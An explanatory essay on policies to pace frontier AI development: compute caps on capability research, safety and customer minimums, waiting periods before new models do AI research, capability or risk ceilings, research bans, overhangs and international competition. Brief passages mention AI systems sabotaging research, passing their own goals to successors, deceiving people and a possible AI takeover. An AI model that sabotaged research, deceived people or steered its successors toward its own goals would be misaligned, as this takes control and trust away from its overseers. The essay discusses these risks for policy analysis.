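The strongest reason to doubt that a cap would make competition harder to observe is that most other ways to compete also need chips. Larsen and Dean's system would record reinforcement learning, experiments, data generation and internal coding agents. If a company moved compute from its main training run to experiments, its published total for capability research would stay the same, because that category includes both. But the company's database would list the code, datasets and chip-hours for each job, so an auditor could see the shift. A regulator who received those details could then decide whether to tighten the rule.

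AI agents could make research easier to observe. A human researcher can think about an algorithm without leaving a record, but an agent does all its thinking on a chip. If companies replace human researchers with agents, more of their research will show up in chip-hours, and the logs would connect each agent to the experiments it started. Human researchers' ideas also leave a trace eventually, because someone has to test them.

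Some inputs would still not appear in the compute records. Tasks written by human experts require almost no computing from the developer until it trains on them. An auditor could find the payments for these tasks, but would need the company's financial records as well as its chip logs. Hiring would show up in the payroll, but an auditor could not tell from the payroll how good a new researcher is.

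Knowledge that researchers bring from a competitor is harder still to track, since the records would show only that the company ran fewer experiments. A chip-hour also yields more progress when researchers or agents choose better experiments. A company could truthfully report the same research compute every two weeks for a year while its methods became three times as efficient. Disclosures can therefore show where a company directs its effort, but a regulator who wants to know how fast AI is advancing must also test the models. Lifland considers such tests highly desirable for every proposal to slow development, and essential for some.

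## What could be limited besides the size of training runs?

Governments could limit the compute that developers use for research, the AI models that help with that research, the capability or risk of the resulting models, or the research itself. Most of these limits leave developers fewer substitutes than a cap on the size of training runs does, but the broadest ones require more inspection and harder judgments.

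Delaying a training run while research continues may do very little to postpone dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is delaying a pretraining run by six weeks without stopping its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model in which this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

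| Limit | Substitutes it closes | Substitutes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute for capability research | Experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data, research agents | Hiring, expert-written data, better use of each chip, buying more chips |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety work | The same, because little compute is left over | The same, plus safety work that also improves capabilities |
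| Only older models may do AI research | The newest research agents | More copies of older agents, experiments, larger runs, hiring |
| Ceiling on measured capability | Every route to the abilities it measures | Unmeasured abilities, research saved for later |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Any route that assessors judge too dangerous | Any route that they judge safe, rightly or wrongly |
| Ban on capability research | Algorithmic research as well as training | Secret work and work in countries outside the agreement |

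### Limits on how companies use their chips

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed that companies use at most 15% of their compute for capability research. A company could avoid the limit by paying an outside firm to do the computing, or by classifying capability research as something else. Larsen and Dean worry about these two loopholes in particular because either could arise without anyone intending to deceive.

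Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. Tadepalli's formula for research can help check whether that estimate is plausible. In Larsen and Dean's invented example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, so the cap removes about three quarters of it. With the same human staff, research would continue at 52% of its former speed. If AI agents did all the work, fewer chips would also mean fewer researchers, and research would slow to 23% of its former speed.

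At 52%, a year's delay implies that the explosion would otherwise have come about 13 months after the cap began. At 23%, it would have come in less than four months. The estimate therefore makes sense if an explosion is already close.

Growth in the number of chips works against the cap. If a company's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year, as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, then after a year or so 15% of the stock would do as much computing as 64% did at the start. That would still be much less than without the cap.

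The delay also depends on how much researchers need experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on experiment compute, so in its model, halving compute growth also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If people or agents can find better methods without more experiments, the delay from a cap would be shorter.

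*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends three layers: a cap on each company's total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on single training runs. The cap on single runs guards against cheating, because one enormous run is harder to disguise as work for customers than many small experiments are. The tax lets companies do more research as research becomes more valuable to them, which relieves some of the pressure on the limit but also weakens the limit over time.

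Capability research could also be limited by setting minimums for other uses of compute. In an example from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research and everything else, a third of what Larsen and Dean would allow.

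The company would have to publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions, so it would gain little from using its safety research compute for secret capability work. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether the research was really about safety. But publication would also give rivals any capability improvements the work produced by accident.

Requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute to serve customers would suit some companies better than others. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested moving more of Meta's compute from research to serving users, and that cynics see this as playing to Meta's strengths. A company with few customers would have to cut its prices to fill the required share, or leave chips idle.

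### Limits on AI that does AI research

Lifland and colleagues also suggest allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback from better models to faster research. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or give its own goals to its successor.

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a shorter version as a legal speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the proposal, as Lifland quotes it, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, while still permitting the routine help with coding and data that companies have used for years.

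Lifland reports estimates for a wait of this length, assuming it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The median delay is about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The second delay is probably longer because the company has to wait again for each new generation of research agents.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept the wait throughout, Lifland's figures for the two milestones would be about two weeks and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to the decisive level of capability. Six waits total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because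 researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

A waiting period does not limit any other input. The company can run more copies of its older agents, do more experiments and train larger models. If the rule covers only a company's internal use, a separate research firm could buy access to the new model as soon as it went on sale.

Such rules are therefore probably better as an addition to a compute cap than as a replacement. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap as about as good as a waiting period, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more long-term benefits.

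### Limits on capability, risk or research

A ceiling on measured capability limits the result, however the developer achieved it, as a catch quota limits the fish caught rather than the number of boats. In September 2026 Amodei considered both this and a cap on research compute. By November he preferred to block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, he preferred this because it rewards companies for making models safer, whereas a compute cap only slows them down.

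Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, for example by keeping the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company at that limit would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods even if those methods needed ten times as much compute, and they could advance faster when they had good evidence of safety.

Nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably. Two competent assessors could reach very different figures, and a government could abuse its discretion to favour one company. Lifland and colleagues therefore consider the risk ceiling the best rule in principle but hard to carry out. A compute cap is cruder but easier to check, because an auditor can count chips.

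Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict research as well as training. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Restricting research would keep better algorithms from gradually weakening the limit on training runs. Larsen and Dean name this agreement as one possible successor to their cap because they think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

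A single company could restrict its own research more simply. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that could cover small capability experiments as well as large training runs. The company would define the pause in terms of its existing teams, move their members to safety research or products, and resume if its rivals did not follow. No definition would have to fit every company, but only while the pause remained voluntary.

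### What happens when a limit ends

Suppose a company's largest training run doubles in size every year, and better methods triple what it gets from the same compute. The compute needed to match its best model using the original methods then grows sixfold a year. The table compares this growth with growth under two limits that each last two years. One forbids new frontier training runs, and the other freezes their size. After either limit ends, the company needs six months to train a new model.

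| Years from the start | No limit | No frontier training | Size of runs frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 88 | 88 | 88 |

Suppose frontier training is banned, but a company's researchers continue to run small experiments. After two years their methods are nine times as efficient, but the company has not used them in a frontier model. This unused gain is a *software overhang*. The company could also do a training run four times as large as before, which is a *hardware overhang*. When the ban ends, it uses both and makes two and a half years of progress in six months.

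A freeze on the size of runs creates much less software overhang, because the company uses new methods as it finds them, except for those that help only in large runs. Most of the jump when the freeze ends comes from larger runs that the company could not do before.

The catch-up would probably be incomplete. During a ban on training, research agents would stop improving, so research may slow down. If methods only doubled each year until the ban ended, the company's new model would be at 39 instead of 88, a lasting delay of about five months. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also argues that leading models attract researchers to the field, so holding models back makes a full recovery less likely. But a ban could also free chips for experiments, which could speed research up.

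The benefit of a temporary limit also depends on when it gives people more time. Suppose models become dangerous at 30 on this scale, and people can prepare best by studying models between 10 and 30. Without a limit, the company takes about seven months to cross that range. Either two-year limit postpones the dangerous model by about seven months, but the company then skips the whole range in one training run. If the freeze on run size stayed in place until models had passed 30, crossing the range would take a year.

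*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends starting a slowdown before this critical period and continuing it until the period ends. But a long limit becomes harder to enforce as overhang builds up. In the example, after two years anyone with the new methods could match the frozen model with a ninth of the original compute, so more companies and countries could reach or exceed it.

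Larsen and colleagues reply that a limit that creates an overhang is harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the delay prevented. Some limits may also never end, or may end gradually enough to avoid a jump. Two extra years could be enough to pass a law, secure a company's computers or negotiate a treaty, even if capabilities later caught up completely.

The value of extra time for safety research depends on which models are available to study. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks even a year or two of extra work on them could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a delay now is worthwhile even if the company later jumps over the range just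 below dangerous capability. But if the most important problems appear only in that range, much of the delay would come before researchers could study them.

Other limits also leave companies with resources they can use once the limits end. Larsen and colleagues point out that when a cap on research compute ended, a company could move its chips back to capability research. When a waiting period ended, it could immediately use its newest models for research. Both rules leave a smaller stock of unused methods than a ban on frontier training does, because the company keeps using what it discovers.

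### What it costs to close more channels

A cap on research compute requires records of every job on a company's chips. A rule about older models also requires auditors to recognise when an agent is doing AI research rather than ordinary programming. A ban on research would extend inspection to people who may not need a computer at all. Universities, start-ups and independent programmers would be much harder to inspect than a few large data centres.

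A research ban would probably also require limits on publication, since anyone can use a published method. Those limits would slow useful work outside the AI race, such as making medical models cheaper to run. They would also conflict with the proposal that companies publish their safety research, because the same paper may explain both how to control a model and how to improve it.

Definitions also become harder to write. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and capabilities, so under Larsen and Dean's broad definition a company at the cap would have to give up other research to do it. A narrower definition that exempted safety work would not limit this training, but it would give companies a reason to describe capability research as safety research.

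Gan finds that this overlap matters for minimum shares too. In his model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing which methods will work, unless safety research also advances capabilities. A lot of current safety research probably does advance capabilities.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes one compromise, in which a company gets a larger research allowance once a regulator has approved its evidence of safety. This would give the company a commercial reason to do safety work, but it would also require the difficult risk assessments that a simple compute cap avoids.

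### Critics of pacing

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and interest. On this view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to abandon a technology as valuable as AI for an extremely long time, and that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. The fear of an AI winter is also a weaker objection to a cap on research compute than to a complete pause, because companies under a cap could still sell access to their models and might have more chips for doing so. But investors would expect slower growth, and some might leave.

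In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing down but calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Leicht also calls a pause a blunder and considers limits on inputs fairly easy to game. He would combine such limits with safety standards and a limit on how much progress companies may make at a time. He warns that if nobody prepares a workable scheme, frightened politicians will use a blunt measure, such as shutting down a company.

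Leicht distinguishes pacing, which means slowing AI down, from safety regulation, such as requiring better security, testing and monitoring. A government could do either without the other. People who distrust compute caps may prefer safeguards aimed at a particular danger, such as cyberattacks, because these don't restrict harmless research. But targeted safeguards work only against dangers that someone has identified and knows how to prevent.

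Gan's results offer some support for putting safety work ahead of slowing research. In his model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, the best rule he tested that also takes compute from capability research gives a risk within one percentage point of these figures.

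These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. Even if they are right, a large chance of catastrophe remains. Reserving 70% of compute for customers would rule out most of this approach, because the extra safety compute would have to come mainly from capability research.

### Would the race move to whoever is outside the cap?

A cap on the largest companies would let smaller ones catch up, as happened with the follower in the earlier contest example. A company might also split into several firms to get several allowances. Two firms could do twice as much research as one under a fixed limit per company. If the limit were instead on the share devoted to research, a research-only firm would break the rule unless it was small enough to be exempt. A regulator would therefore have to count firms with the same owners as one company,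 and perhaps also firms closely tied by contract.

Foreign competitors are harder to include. Parrack suggests that the United States could match China's speed of research with a fraction of its own compute, or set its research compute at twice China's and extend its lead. Whether a cap allows either depends on its level. Suppose a leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, and each initially uses 64% of its compute for capability research. A 20% cap on the American lab alone would leave it with 9% more research compute than its rival, while a 15% cap would leave it with 18% less. A cap of about 37% would leave it with twice as much.

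With these shares, which are only illustrative, a cap tight enough to delay an intelligence explosion by a year might eliminate an American lab's advantage in research compute. The lab would not lose its lead immediately, since it would start with better models and could use its other chips to serve customers.

Slowing frontier AI development in the United States would also slow China somewhat. Lifland and colleagues note that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

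That advantage might last through a delay of several months, but not through a slowdown of many years. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long is necessary to make the risk very small, so international coordination is probably required. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about an international agreement, though fairly pessimistic about both. It describes the concentrated supply of AI chips as a significant source of leverage. An agreement that included China would bring the largest outside competitor under the cap, but each side would then have to trust that the other had no hidden data centres or secret research.
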